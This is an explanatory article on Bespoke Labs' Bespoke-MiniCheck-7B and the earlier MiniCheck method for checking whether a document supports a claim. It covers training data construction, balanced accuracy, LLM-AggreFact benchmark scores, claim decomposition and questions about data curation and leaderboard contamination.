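# Alex Dimakis and Bespoke-MiniCheck: small models that check whether AI answers are supported by their sources

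## The task of checking a claim against a document, and Dimakis's part in it

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is a small language model that takes a document and a sentence and outputs whether the document supports the sentence. A model that does this is called a checker. Bespoke Labs, a company in Mountain View, California, released it in August 2024 as a tool for catching hallucinations, meaning unsupported content from a language model. Here, these are mostly statements in a model's answer that have no basis in the document it was given to work from.

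The "7B" means the model has roughly 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is far fewer than in the large general-purpose models that can do the same job. The model builds on a method for training small checkers that Tang, Laban and Durrett had published four months earlier in *MiniCheck* (2024).

### Alex Dimakis and Bespoke Labs

Alex Dimakis is a professor at UC Berkeley and the chief scientist of Bespoke Labs, according to the company's site. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2008 and is also an adjunct professor at the University of Texas at Austin, according to his faculty page there. He founded Bespoke Labs in 2024 with Mahesh Sathiamoorthy, its chief executive. Sathiamoorthy had done research with Dimakis as a graduate student and later worked at Google, according to a speaker profile from AI Engineer, a conference organiser.

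The company's stated mission was at first data curation, which means choosing, cleaning and generating the examples a model learns from. Bespoke Labs' *About us*, an early team page, promised to give every developer tools for this. The checker dates from the company's first year. The business has since changed. In *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, Dina (2026) reported in July 2026 that investors had put $40 million into the company to build simulated environments where AI agents train and take tests.

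Dimakis is best described as a co-founder of Bespoke Labs, the company that scaled up the *MiniCheck* method, and as one of the people who did the scaling. The model card (the documentation published with a model) for *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* credits Liyan Tang, Negin Raoof, Trung Vu, Greg Durrett, Dimakis and Sathiamoorthy, but does not list their individual contributions. Dimakis is not an author of the *MiniCheck* paper, so the method and the benchmark are not his. Tang and Durrett worked on both projects. They are authors of the paper and appear on the company's early team page, Tang as an intern from UT Austin and Durrett as an adviser. The company describes its own contribution as a bigger model and a better selection of training data.

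### Support is not truth

"Hallucination" is a broad term that can include invention the user wants, as when a model writes a short story. Bespoke Labs' *Hallucinations, Fact checking, Entailment and all that. What does it all mean?*, an unsigned post on the company's site, sets such cases aside and narrows the problem to *grounded factuality*, which is whether a claim is supported by its grounding document, the text it is checked against.

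The post's example is the capital of Greece. Athens is the capital today, but Nafplio was the capital from 1827 to 1834, so a model that names Athens when discussing the Greece of 1828 has hallucinated. However, "Athens was the capital in 1828" is false, so a reader could object to it without a document. A present-tense claim better shows the difference between being false and being unsupported. Suppose the document describes Greece in 1828 and names Nafplio as the capital, and the claim is "Athens is the capital of Greece." The claim is true, but the document does not support it, so the right verdict is "unsupported".

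A document can also support a claim that is false. If a guidebook misprints the date of a battle, it supports a claim that repeats the wrong date. Wikipedia's editors rely on this distinction between support and truth when a subject is contested. The post quotes a Wikipedia sentence about Jim Marrs's book *Crossfire*, in which Marrs relates that several people said the FBI had intimidated them into changing their accounts of the Kennedy assassination. Anyone can check that sentence against the book, and the editors don't have to settle whether the FBI intimidated these people.

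Checking a claim only against a given document means that the answer can be found in that document. In principle, a checker needs no knowledge of history or medicine, only the ability to read closely. But its verdict can be no better than the document. The task also leaves out the many errors a model makes when it answers from memory, with no document. The maintainers of LLM-AggreFact, the main public ranking of checkers, say in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* that such errors are not their focus.

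Linguists and computer scientists worked for years on nearly the same problem under the name *textual entailment*, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. That task usually has three possible answers: the text supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. *MiniCheck* merges the last two into "unsupported" because contradictions were rare in its test data. A claim that names Athens as the capital therefore gets the same verdict whether the document names Nafplio or never mentions a capital. This loses information that would help a user decide whether to delete a sentence or look for a better source.

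### Why a model with sources still needs checking

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not remove the need to check claims against sources, though it may seem to. A RAG system searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question, so that the model can use them in writing its answer. By early 2024, sellers of legal research software were advertising RAG as a near-complete fix for hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero.

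Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested those promises in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote more than 200 legal queries and registered them in advance so that they could not change them to suit the results. They ran the queries on three products from the two companies and on GPT-4, which had no legal database, and read the answers by hand. The three legal products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, so retrieval did help. The most accurate, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the queries correctly, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly. Bespoke Labs cites the 17% to 33% range in its post as the reason RAG systems need a checker. The figures describe products on sale in the spring of 2024 and are little guide to the error rates of legal software now.

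The range also includes errors that a checker could not catch. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information *or* wrongly asserted that a source supported it, and only the second kind is a failure of grounding. For example, Westlaw's product cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist, and a checker given the actual rules ought to reject that sentence. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had discarded it in 2022. A checker given a court opinion from before 2022 would be right to pass that sentence, because the opinion would support it. The fault would lie with the search step for choosing an outdated document.

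### The checker as a function

*Reduce hallucinations with Bespoke-Minicheck* (2024), a post by Ollama, a company whose software runs models on a user's own machine, describes using the checker after a RAG system has produced an answer. The checker compares the answer with the retrieved text and outputs "Yes" or "No".

The *MiniCheck* authors write this as a function of two inputs, a document D and a claim c:

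M(D, c) ∈ {0, 1}

The value is 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The model first produces a score, normally between 0 and 1, and a threshold, normally 0.5, turns that score into a 1 or 0. In an example on the model card for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the document is a single sentence about students who gather in a school library to study for their final exams. The claim that the students are preparing for an examination scores 0.984, so M returns 1. The claim that they are on vacation scores 0.011, so M returns 0.

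Real answers run to many sentences, and a RAG system usually fetches several documents. The procedure is to split the answer into sentences, treat each one as a claim, and run M on every pairing of a claim with one of its documents. A claim then takes the highest value it received:

verdict on c = max over j of M(Dⱼ, c)

A sentence counts as supported if at least one document supports it. For example, checking a two-sentence answer against three documents takes six checks. If the first sentence scores 0, 1 and 0, it passes because the second document supports it. If the second sentence scores 0, 0 and 0, it fails, and the user can see which sentence to distrust. Bespoke Labs also suggests averaging the scores of all the sentences into one score for the whole answer, though an average can hide one unsupported sentence among nine supported ones.

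This procedure makes two assumptions. The first is that a single document contains everything needed to support the claim. If one document gives a company's revenue for 2022 and another gives it for 2023, neither alone supports the sentence "revenue doubled", so the maximum is 0. The paper suggests joining the documents into one longer text before checking, though its own test data showed no need for this. The second assumption is that each sentence makes sense alone. "She resigned the following year" does not, and a checker that sees only that sentence has to guess who "she" is. A separate step can rewrite such sentences with the names and dates filled in, but this takes another call to a language model.

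Taking the maximum also makes a checker more lenient as more documents are fetched, because each one is another chance for a mistaken "yes". Suppose a checker wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 10% of the time on any one document, and its mistakes on different documents are independent. With five documents, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The true figure would be lower, because mistakes on similar documents are unlikely to be fully independent.

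A single sentence can be hard to check even against a single document, because it may contain several atomic facts, the smallest separate statements into which a sentence can be divided. The *MiniCheck* paper gives the example of a transcript excerpt in which two speakers discuss which problems are within airlines' control. A model summarised it by writing that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, but that experts disagree. That sentence contains four atomic facts: the airlines' view on weather, their view on labour, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the transcript, the expert says he understands about the weather and objects only to the excuse about labour. The transcript therefore supports every fact except the experts' disagreement about weather, and that one error makes the whole sentence unsupported. To judge the sentence correctly, a checker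 has to identify all four facts without being given a list, and connect remarks that different speakers made at different points.

One way around the difficulty is to break each sentence into atomic facts and check them one by one, but the number of checks climbs quickly. In an earlier benchmark, short biographies of 110 to 150 words each yielded 26 to 41 atomic facts. Checking each fact against five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography. The leaderboard's maintainers estimate that verifying an answer with a large commercial model can cost more than ten times as much as writing it. This expense explains the interest in models small enough to run cheaply, and in checking whole sentences.

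### Balanced accuracy

Most sentences that a modern language model writes from a document are supported by it, so ordinary accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor way to score a checker. If 90 out of 100 claims are supported, a checker that accepts every claim without reading it is right 90% of the time.

Researchers in this field therefore mostly use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts (the true positive rate) and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects (the true negative rate).

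balanced accuracy = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ]

TP is the number of supported claims that the checker accepted, and FN is the number that it wrongly rejected. TN is the number of unsupported claims that it rejected, and FP is the number that it wrongly accepted. The checker that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 90/90 and a true negative rate of 0/10, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin would give on average. The table compares this checker with two other imaginary ones on the same 100 claims.

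| Checker | Supported claims accepted (of 90) | Unsupported claims rejected (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 72 | 8 | 80% | 80% |

The first checker has higher plain accuracy than the third, even though it never catches an unsupported claim. Balanced accuracy ranks them correctly because it gives each item in the rare class far more weight. In this example, one more mistake on an unsupported claim lowers the score by 5 points, compared with about half a point for a supported claim. When a test set contains few unsupported claims, a handful of disputed human labels can therefore change a checker's score noticeably.

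Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also behave very differently. A checker that accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 70% of unsupported ones scores 80%, and so does one that accepts 70% and rejects 90%. On the 100 claims above, the first flags 16 claims and misses 3 unsupported ones. The second misses only 1 but flags 36, of which 27 are supported.

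## April 2024: how MiniCheck was trained and what it showed

In early 2024, checking a model's answers meant choosing between an accurate checker and a cheap one. Price mattered because each fact is checked separately. A short biography in *FActScore* (2023), a benchmark that scores a text by the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports, takes well over a hundred checks. GPT-4 was among the most accurate checkers, but every check was a paid request. Small specialised checkers cost very little to run, but the best of them, AlignScore, scored about five points lower. *MiniCheck*, released in April 2024 and presented that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, describes an attempt to close that gap with better training data.

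The researchers thought that small checkers failed because a sentence may contain several facts and the evidence for one fact may be scattered over several sentences. The summary about airlines, weather and labour has both problems. Existing entailment datasets had few examples this complex, and the human-labelled collections of real model errors were mostly meant for testing. A common remedy is to have a large model label existing examples and then train a small model on those labels. But realistic examples to label were also missing, so the researchers used GPT-4 to create them in two ways.

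### From a claim to documents

The first method starts with a claim that a person wrote and creates documents based on it. The researchers used about 400 claims from Wikipedia. An invented claim illustrates the steps: "The Elden Bridge opened in 1932 and is 400 metres long."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts. Here there are two, the opening year and the length.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support the fact only when read together. For the year, they could be "The bridge opened two years after the town hall" and "The town hall opened in 1930." For the length, they could be "The bridge has eight equal spans, laid end to end" and "Each span is 50 metres long."
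3. GPT-4 writes a short news article that includes all four sentences in its own words. The prompt forbids it to state any conclusion, so the article never mentions 1932 or 400 metres. A reader has to work them out. This article supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another article from only three of the sentences. Without the town hall's date, nothing in the article shows when the bridge opened, so the article does not support the claim.
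5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts into every possible combination, and the researchers pair each resulting claim with each article.

The table gives the labels for three of the articles.

| Article | "The bridge opened in 1932" | "The bridge is 400 metres long" | The whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the town hall's date | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
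| Without the length of a span | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Leaving out each of the four sentences in turn gives four incomplete articles. Pairing these and the complete article with each of the three claims gives up to 15 labelled examples. A claim with *n* facts yields up to (2*n* + 1)(2ⁿ − 1) examples, which is 49 for three facts. The researchers got 7,000 examples from this method.

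A model in training will learn any pattern that predicts the label. On ordinary data, a checker could do fairly well by measuring how many words the claim and the document share, or by checking one fact and ignoring the rest. Both shortcuts fail on these near-duplicates, where the model has to check every fact to get the label right each time. In the last column of the table, the claim stays the same and the articles contain almost the same information, but the label changes when one sentence is missing. In the second row, a single article supports one claim but not another.

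One example from the training data is the claim that the Tijuana Stadium, which has room for 3,000 people, was housing more than 5,000 migrants from a caravan. One article supports the capacity indirectly, by stating that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled that. Another article gives the 1,500 figure but omits the renovation, so it doesn't support the claim, even though the stadium, the caravan and the number of migrants all match.

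The label mostly follows from how each article was built, and GPT-4 only answers easier questions, such as whether the article mentions a particular sentence. The researchers chose this over the simpler method of asking GPT-4 whether each finished article supported the claim, because they expected that method to produce many wrong labels. For the incomplete articles, GPT-4 checks whether the fact still follows from the remaining sentence of the pair and the claim's other facts. The researchers discarded the 53% of incomplete articles that still supported the claim.

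### From a document to claims

The first method's weakness is that GPT-4 writes the documents, while a checker will mostly be used on documents written by people. The second method therefore starts from about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words each. The researchers cut each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarised each chunk in a sentence of at most 15 words. They assumed these summaries were accurate, because language models rarely make mistakes when summarising such short texts.

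As before, GPT-3.5 splits the summary into atomic facts and merges them into shorter claims. The researchers then delete one sentence of the chunk at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 judges whether the shortened chunk still supports each atomic fact. If D₋ⱼ is the chunk without sentence *j*, the label of a claim c is

label(D₋ⱼ, c) = min over facts a in c of Ent(D₋ⱼ, a)

where Ent is GPT-4's verdict, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. One lost fact is enough to make the whole claim unsupported.

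The researchers also paired each summary with the other two chunks of its article. News reports often repeat their main points in different words, so a chunk may support a summary that GPT-4 wrote from another part of the article. These pairs are harder because the wording matches less closely. This produced another 7,000 examples, of which 65% were unsupported, compared with 42% for the first method.

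To check the labels from both methods, three of the researchers labelled 80 of the examples by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched the agreed ones 80% of the time for the first method and 78% for the second. Individual researchers matched them 85% and 88% of the time, respectively. The sample is small, but it suggests that about one training label in five was wrong or at least open to dispute. One disputed claim was that a woman lived with and later married James Ballard in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge. The generated article placed the couple there only after the wedding. A reader could reasonably guess that they married there, but the article doesn't quite establish it.

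### The training mix

The training data combined the 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from ANLI, a textual entailment dataset that people wrote to fool models. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how online workers received a passage and a label (entailment, contradiction or neutral) and wrote a statement to fit the label but fool a model. For example, one passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons "are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model wrongly judged that this followed from the passage. Other people verified the statements that fooled the model. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, training a stronger model after each, and collected 162,865 training examples.

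The *MiniCheck* researchers kept only examples that the ANLI models had got wrong, and found that adding more did not help. They relabeled "contradiction" and "neutral" as "unsupported", then trained Flan-T5-Large, an existing model with 770 million parameters, on the combined data to produce MiniCheck-FT5. The model did better when the examples built from real news articles came last in training, perhaps because this readjusted it to human writing after the generated articles.

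### The benchmark and the scores

To test their checkers, the researchers combined 10 existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact. In each one, people had labelled whether a document supported a claim. The researchers left out datasets with planted errors, to measure mistakes that models make naturally. They also left out *FActScore*, because its human labellers may have relied on different articles from the ones a checker would receive. The test portion has about 13,000 document-claim pairs. All scores in the table are balanced accuracy.

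| Dataset | Claims | Test pairs | Unsupported | AlignScore | GPT-4 | MiniCheck-FT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% | 52.4 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries in a shorter style | 558 | 49% | 71.4 | 76.5 | 74.3 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% | 69.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% | 72.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
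| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with cited pages | 358 | 69% | 66.0 | 80.4 | 72.2 |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 85.3 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 69.6 | 67.6 | 74.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic facts from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% | 74.3 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 58.3 | 59.2 | 59.0 |
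| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% | 84.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| **Average** | | | | **70.4** | **75.3** | **74.7** |

MiniCheck-FT5 came within 0.6 points of GPT-4 on average, but GPT-4 was 8 points ahead on WiCE, which has long documents and human-written claims. MiniCheck-FT5 was 7 points ahead on answers from AI search engines. On ExpertQA, none of the 18 models in the paper's main comparison scored above 60.

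The average also gives every dataset the same weight, so the 358 pairs in WiCE count as much as the 3,702 in ExpertQA. AggreFact-CNN has only about 56 unsupported claims, so one more mistake among them lowers the score for that dataset by almost a point. Some of the human labels are questionable. A gap of 0.6 is therefore too small to rank the two models, and it is fair to describe MiniCheck as about as accurate as the GPT-4 of early 2024.

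The lead over AlignScore is clearer, though part of it comes from the choice of threshold. The researchers used the middle of each checker's range of scores, usually 0.5, because a user with new documents has no labelled data to tune the threshold. When they tuned it separately for each dataset, AlignScore rose to 72.2 and MiniCheck-FT5 only to 75.1, which cut the lead from 4.3 points to 2.9. The researchers also took AlignScore's underlying model, already trained on 4.7 million examples, and trained it further on their 14,000, which raised its score at the standard threshold from 70.4 to 72.7.

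### The cost comparison

Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4, more than 400 times as much. Claude 3 Opus, another large model of the time, cost $165 and scored 74.1. The MiniCheck-FT5 figure assumes one graphics processor rented at $0.80 an hour, so the job took about 18 minutes. AlignScore cost slightly less, at $0.20, but MiniCheck-FT5 was the first to come close to GPT-4's accuracy at such a low price.

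The cost ratio depends on how people use the large model. The main test sent GPT-4 the full document with each claim. When several sentences share a document, as in a summary, GPT-4 can judge them all in one request. On the two TofuEval datasets, this cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with almost no change in accuracy. Checking sentences together saves little when each has its own retrieved documents. The ratio also reflects early 2024 prices.

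### Which part of the training data mattered

To find out what the synthetic data contributed, the researchers retrained MiniCheck-FT5 without parts of it.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 74.7 |
| Without the claim-to-document examples | 72.7 |
| Without the document-to-claim examples | 71.5 |
| ANLI examples only | 59.9 |

Either method alone recovers most of the benefit, and the two together do somewhat better. Much of the drop of almost 15 points in the last row again comes from the threshold. With a tuned threshold, the ANLI model scored 69.1, compared with 75.1 for the full model. So the synthetic data made the model about 6 points better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. It also made 0.5 a sensible threshold, which is useful in practice.

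The researchers also tested whether they needed the full procedure. They created simpler datasets of the same size, in which GPT-4 wrote a whole supporting article in one go or inserted errors into accurate summaries. Models trained on these did poorly on held-out examples from the full procedure, and one did worse than guessing. A model trained on data from only one of the two full methods did well on examples from the other, and better than earlier checkers. This comparison favours the full procedure, since the test examples came from it. The gain on LLM-AggreFact is stronger evidence, because people labelled its claims.

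### Splitting claims into atomic facts

The researchers also tested whether splitting claims into atomic facts before checking them was worth the extra checks. They tried it on every dataset except FactCheck-GPT, which already consists of atomic facts. Each claim became two to four facts, and a claim passed only if all of them did.

Splitting claims into separate facts raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points but doubled its cost to $212. AlignScore gained 1.1 points and MiniCheck-FT5 lost 1.4. The researchers concluded that splitting wasn't worth the extra cost until someone showed a clear benefit. One reason splitting can hurt is that each fact is another chance to reject a supported claim by mistake. If a checker accepts 95% of supported facts and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a supported claim with four facts only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time.

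Hu, Long and Wang later ran a similar test with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024). On WiCE, its balanced accuracy was 80.0 with whole claims and between 71.1 and 76.8 with split claims, depending on which of three splitting methods was used. Accuracy fell most with the method that produced the most pieces. On FELM, a set of longer ChatGPT answers, two of the three methods raised accuracy by about 2 points. In cases where splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the researchers found pieces that had lost a key detail, used a vague "they", repeated each other or changed the original meaning.

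Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple formula:

change in accuracy = A(pieces) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

A is the checker's accuracy on text of a given complexity, e is the chance of an error from retrieving documents for the whole claim, and E is the combined chance of errors from splitting the claim and retrieving documents for every piece. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak checker is right on 60% of whole claims and 80% of pieces, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker is right on 85% of whole claims and 90% of pieces, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 81% to 77%. This fits AlignScore's gain and MiniCheck-FT5's loss. It doesn't explain why SummaC-CV, one of the weakest checkers in the *MiniCheck* test, lost 3.3 points, so something besides a checker's strength must also affect the result.

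The size of the pieces may matter too. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that different checkers were most confident at different sizes. One did best with about two facts at a time. They trained a small model to decide when to stop splitting, which raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing splitting methods. They did not test the MiniCheck models.

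Another possible explanation is that splitting a claim helps more when each piece has its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested a general language model on 399 complex claims from Twitter. When each piece came with the correct verdict and its own passage of evidence, chosen by a person, splitting raised macro F1, a score that averages performance over the two labels, from 0.56 to 0.63. That is a best case, because a real system does not have the correct verdicts in advance. When every piece came with the same full set of evidence, the gain was too small to be reliable, and on another dataset splitting made the results worse. The *MiniCheck* test was closer to this second condition, since it paired every fact with the same document. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls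 the evidence on splitting "explicitly mixed", which still seems right.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

*MiniCheck* also tested the step that replaces words like "she" with a name. GPT-4 rewrote claims in seven of the datasets, changing between 11% and 57% of them. This did not help either. GPT-4's average score stayed at 75.3 and MiniCheck-FT5's fell from 74.7 to 74.1, probably because the claim and the document were already about the same subject, so a checker could usually guess who "she" was. The researchers still considered rewriting important for finding the right documents to check claims against.

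Durrett returned to the question two months later with a harder test. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) used 726 claims from generated biographies of people who share a name with someone else. For example, one Dick Hanley swam and another played football, so an article about the wrong man can support a claim that gives only the name. Gunjal and Durrett counted a verdict as correct only if it was also based on the right person's article. Accuracy was 68.7% with plain atomic facts and between 73.4% and 76.2% with three methods of rewriting them to add detail. Too much detail can also cause errors. If a rewritten claim includes a birth date, a document that omits the date doesn't support the claim, even if it supports everything else. In a separate test, between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims, depending on the method, contained unnecessary details that could cause such errors.

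### Limits

MiniCheck-FT5 gives a verdict without a reason, so a user who sees "unsupported" next to a long sentence doesn't know which part failed. Splitting the sentence into separate facts can show which one the model rejected, though it slightly lowers the average score. The researchers trained the model only on English and did not test it in other languages, for lack of human-labelled data. Their benchmark also has no claims that require combining evidence from several documents or from distant parts of a long one, so the score of 74.7 doesn't show how well the model would handle such claims.

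## August 2024: Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard

Four months after the *MiniCheck* paper, Bespoke Labs released a checker ten times the size of MiniCheck-FT5, trained on the same number of examples. That month, the MiniCheck researchers turned their benchmark into a public leaderboard, and the new model took first place with a tiny lead over the best general-purpose model. The company credits much of the improvement to how it selects training data, but nobody has published a test of that claim.

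### What changed in training

| | MiniCheck-FT5 | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Flan-T5-Large | InternLM2.5-7B-Chat |
| Parameters | 0.77 billion | 7.74 billion |
| ANLI examples | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Synthetic examples | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Main writer of the synthetic examples | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B |
| Selection of data | Described in the paper | Proprietary |
| Longest text read in one piece | About 500 tokens | About 32,000 tokens |

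Bespoke Labs built Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B by further training InternLM2.5-7B-Chat, an open chat model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The model's full name, Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, is misleading because "Llama" refers to Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which generated the synthetic training examples. As before, half of these examples start from a claim and half from a document.

The company also applied what it calls "proprietary data curation techniques". It names two, sampling and the choice of additional high-quality sources, but doesn't list the rest. Outsiders therefore know the general method but don't have enough detail to reproduce it.

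### The leaderboard and its eleventh dataset

The researchers added one dataset, RAGTruth, to the benchmark for the launch. It contains responses that six language models wrote from documents they were given, when asked to answer questions, summarise news or turn structured data into prose. People had marked the unsupported words in each response. According to the code repository for *MiniCheck*, the researchers converted RAGTruth into labelled pairs of documents and claims to fit the benchmark, and removed claims that weren't worth checking.

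RAGTruth contains 16,371 of the test set's 29,320 claims, more than the other ten datasets combined, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Every dataset has the same weight in the average, so wrongly rejecting one of WiCE's 111 supported claims lowers a checker's average score about 136 times as much as wrongly rejecting one of RAGTruth's 15,102.

### The scores at release

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy. Bespoke Labs' product page, *Bespoke-Minicheck*, compares this with 71.8% for HHEM 2.1, a rival checker from Vectara. The scores below for other models of the time come from later papers: *ThinknCheck* (2026) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) for GPT-4 Turbo, and *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) for MiniCheck-FT5.

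| Checker | Average on 11 datasets |
|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.0 |
| HHEM 2.1 | 71.8 |

Mistral Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral, also ranked below Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and above the GPT-4 models, according to the LLM-AggreFact launch post.

The lead over HHEM 2.1 is clear, but the 0.2-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not meaningful. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, each worth about 0.08 points of the overall average, so changing about three verdicts there could have reversed the order. The leaderboard does not publish margins of error, but Hobbs and Hinson calculated a 95% confidence interval about two points wide for a newer checker's average on the same test set. It is fair to say that in 2024 a model small enough for a laptop matched the best large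 models on this benchmark, which is impressive even though it did not clearly beat them.

### Comparing 77.4 with the paper's 74.7

The obvious way to measure progress is to subtract the 74.7 that the *MiniCheck* paper reported for MiniCheck-FT5 from 77.4, which gives 2.7 points. But the 74.7 is an average over 10 datasets and the 77.4 is an average over 11. With RAGTruth included, MiniCheck-FT5 averages 75.0. Its RAGTruth score must therefore be about

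75.0 × 11 − 74.7 × 10 = 78

RAGTruth is easier than most of the other datasets, at least for good checkers, so including it raises their averages. When both models are compared on the same datasets, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scores 2.4 points higher than MiniCheck-FT5.

### Did data curation produce the gain?

Bespoke Labs grants that the larger model helped but says that "many improvements come from high-quality curation", and that this establishes the superiority of its technology. The launch post for LLM-AggreFact goes further, calling data curation "the key for small model performance". Neither claim comes with an ablation, a test that changes one ingredient at a time. The *MiniCheck* paper included one for MiniCheck-FT5, but none has been published for the 7B model. The base model, the writer of the synthetic data and the selection process all changed together, so the 2.4 points could have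 come from any of them.

Bespoke Labs argued in its launch post that the 7B model outperformed much larger ones. But those were general-purpose models that had been prompted for this task, not trained for it. MiniCheck-FT5 had already come close to GPT-4 with the original data and a tenth of the 7B model's parameters. Beating large general-purpose models is good evidence for specialised training, but little evidence about Bespoke Labs' way of choosing training examples.

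Model size may explain much of the gain. The *MiniCheck* researchers used the same 35,000 examples to train DeBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters. It scored 72.6, about two points below MiniCheck-FT5, and they attributed the difference to size. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has 7.74 billion parameters to MiniCheck-FT5's 0.77 billion, a much larger gap. Its base model, InternLM2.5, is also newer than Flan-T5. But larger checkers don't always score higher. T5-NLI-Mixed, an older checker with 11 billion parameters and 1.7 million training examples, scored only 61.0 in the same paper.

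The new base model can also read far more text at once. MiniCheck-FT5 must split a long document into pieces and check the claim against each one, so it can miss support that is spread across two pieces. Godbole and Jia tested the effect of this by having the 7B model also read documents in 500-token pieces. On long documents, it then accepted fewer supported claims but rejected more unsupported ones. Since balanced accuracy averages these two rates, the longer window may have changed the kind of mistakes the model makes more than its score.

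There is also evidence that better data can help when the base model stays the same. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o to count how many linked facts a reader must connect to verify a supported claim. In the *MiniCheck* examples built from real documents, 29% of these claims needed two or more, compared with 49% to 57% in RAGTruth, depending on the task. The original training data were therefore simpler than real model output. They then added more complex synthetic examples to the *MiniCheck* training data, kept the same base models, and got better checkers. This makes the curation claim believable, but Bespoke Labs used different examples.

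Two experiments would largely settle the question. The first would train InternLM2.5-7B on the original *MiniCheck* examples, which are public. If it scored close to 77.4, the new data would have added little. The second would train Flan-T5-Large on the new examples to see how far its score rises above 75.0. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor could run the first, but the second needs data that only the company has.

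### Who runs the leaderboard

Tang and Durrett created the benchmark with Laban, ran the leaderboard at its launch, and also helped build the model at the top of it. Tang maintains that model with the company. A careful reader of the model card can infer that the benchmark and the model share creators, because the card calls LLM-AggreFact "our new collected benchmark".

The main danger in such an arrangement is contamination, where benchmark examples, or knowledge of them, end up in the training data. Bespoke Labs says that it did not use the types of error that models make in the benchmark data, and that it chose its data sources independently of the benchmark. Outsiders can't check either claim because the training examples are private. As another safeguard, each benchmark example includes an identifying string that developers can search for in their own training data.

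Outsiders can check the score, however, because the weights and test labels are public and the model card includes a short program that runs the whole evaluation. But nobody can rule out that the base model saw some of the test data before Bespoke Labs trained it, since the underlying datasets were already on the internet. Hobbs and Hinson point out that the same is true of every system on the leaderboard.

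### Using the model

The simplest way to run the checker is with the *MiniCheck* software package, which takes lists of documents and claims and returns a label and a probability for each pair. In the model card's example about students in a library, MiniCheck-FT5 gives the two claims probabilities of 0.981 and 0.007, and the 7B model gives them 0.984 and 0.011. The example is too easy to show which model is more accurate.

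Bespoke Labs also offers the option of assessing a whole answer by counting the sentences the checker rejects instead of averaging the sentence scores. The count is usually more informative. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.01, the average is still a high 0.88, but the count shows that one sentence needs fixing.

The software has to split documents longer than 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words. The company notes that smaller pieces may work better for some uses.

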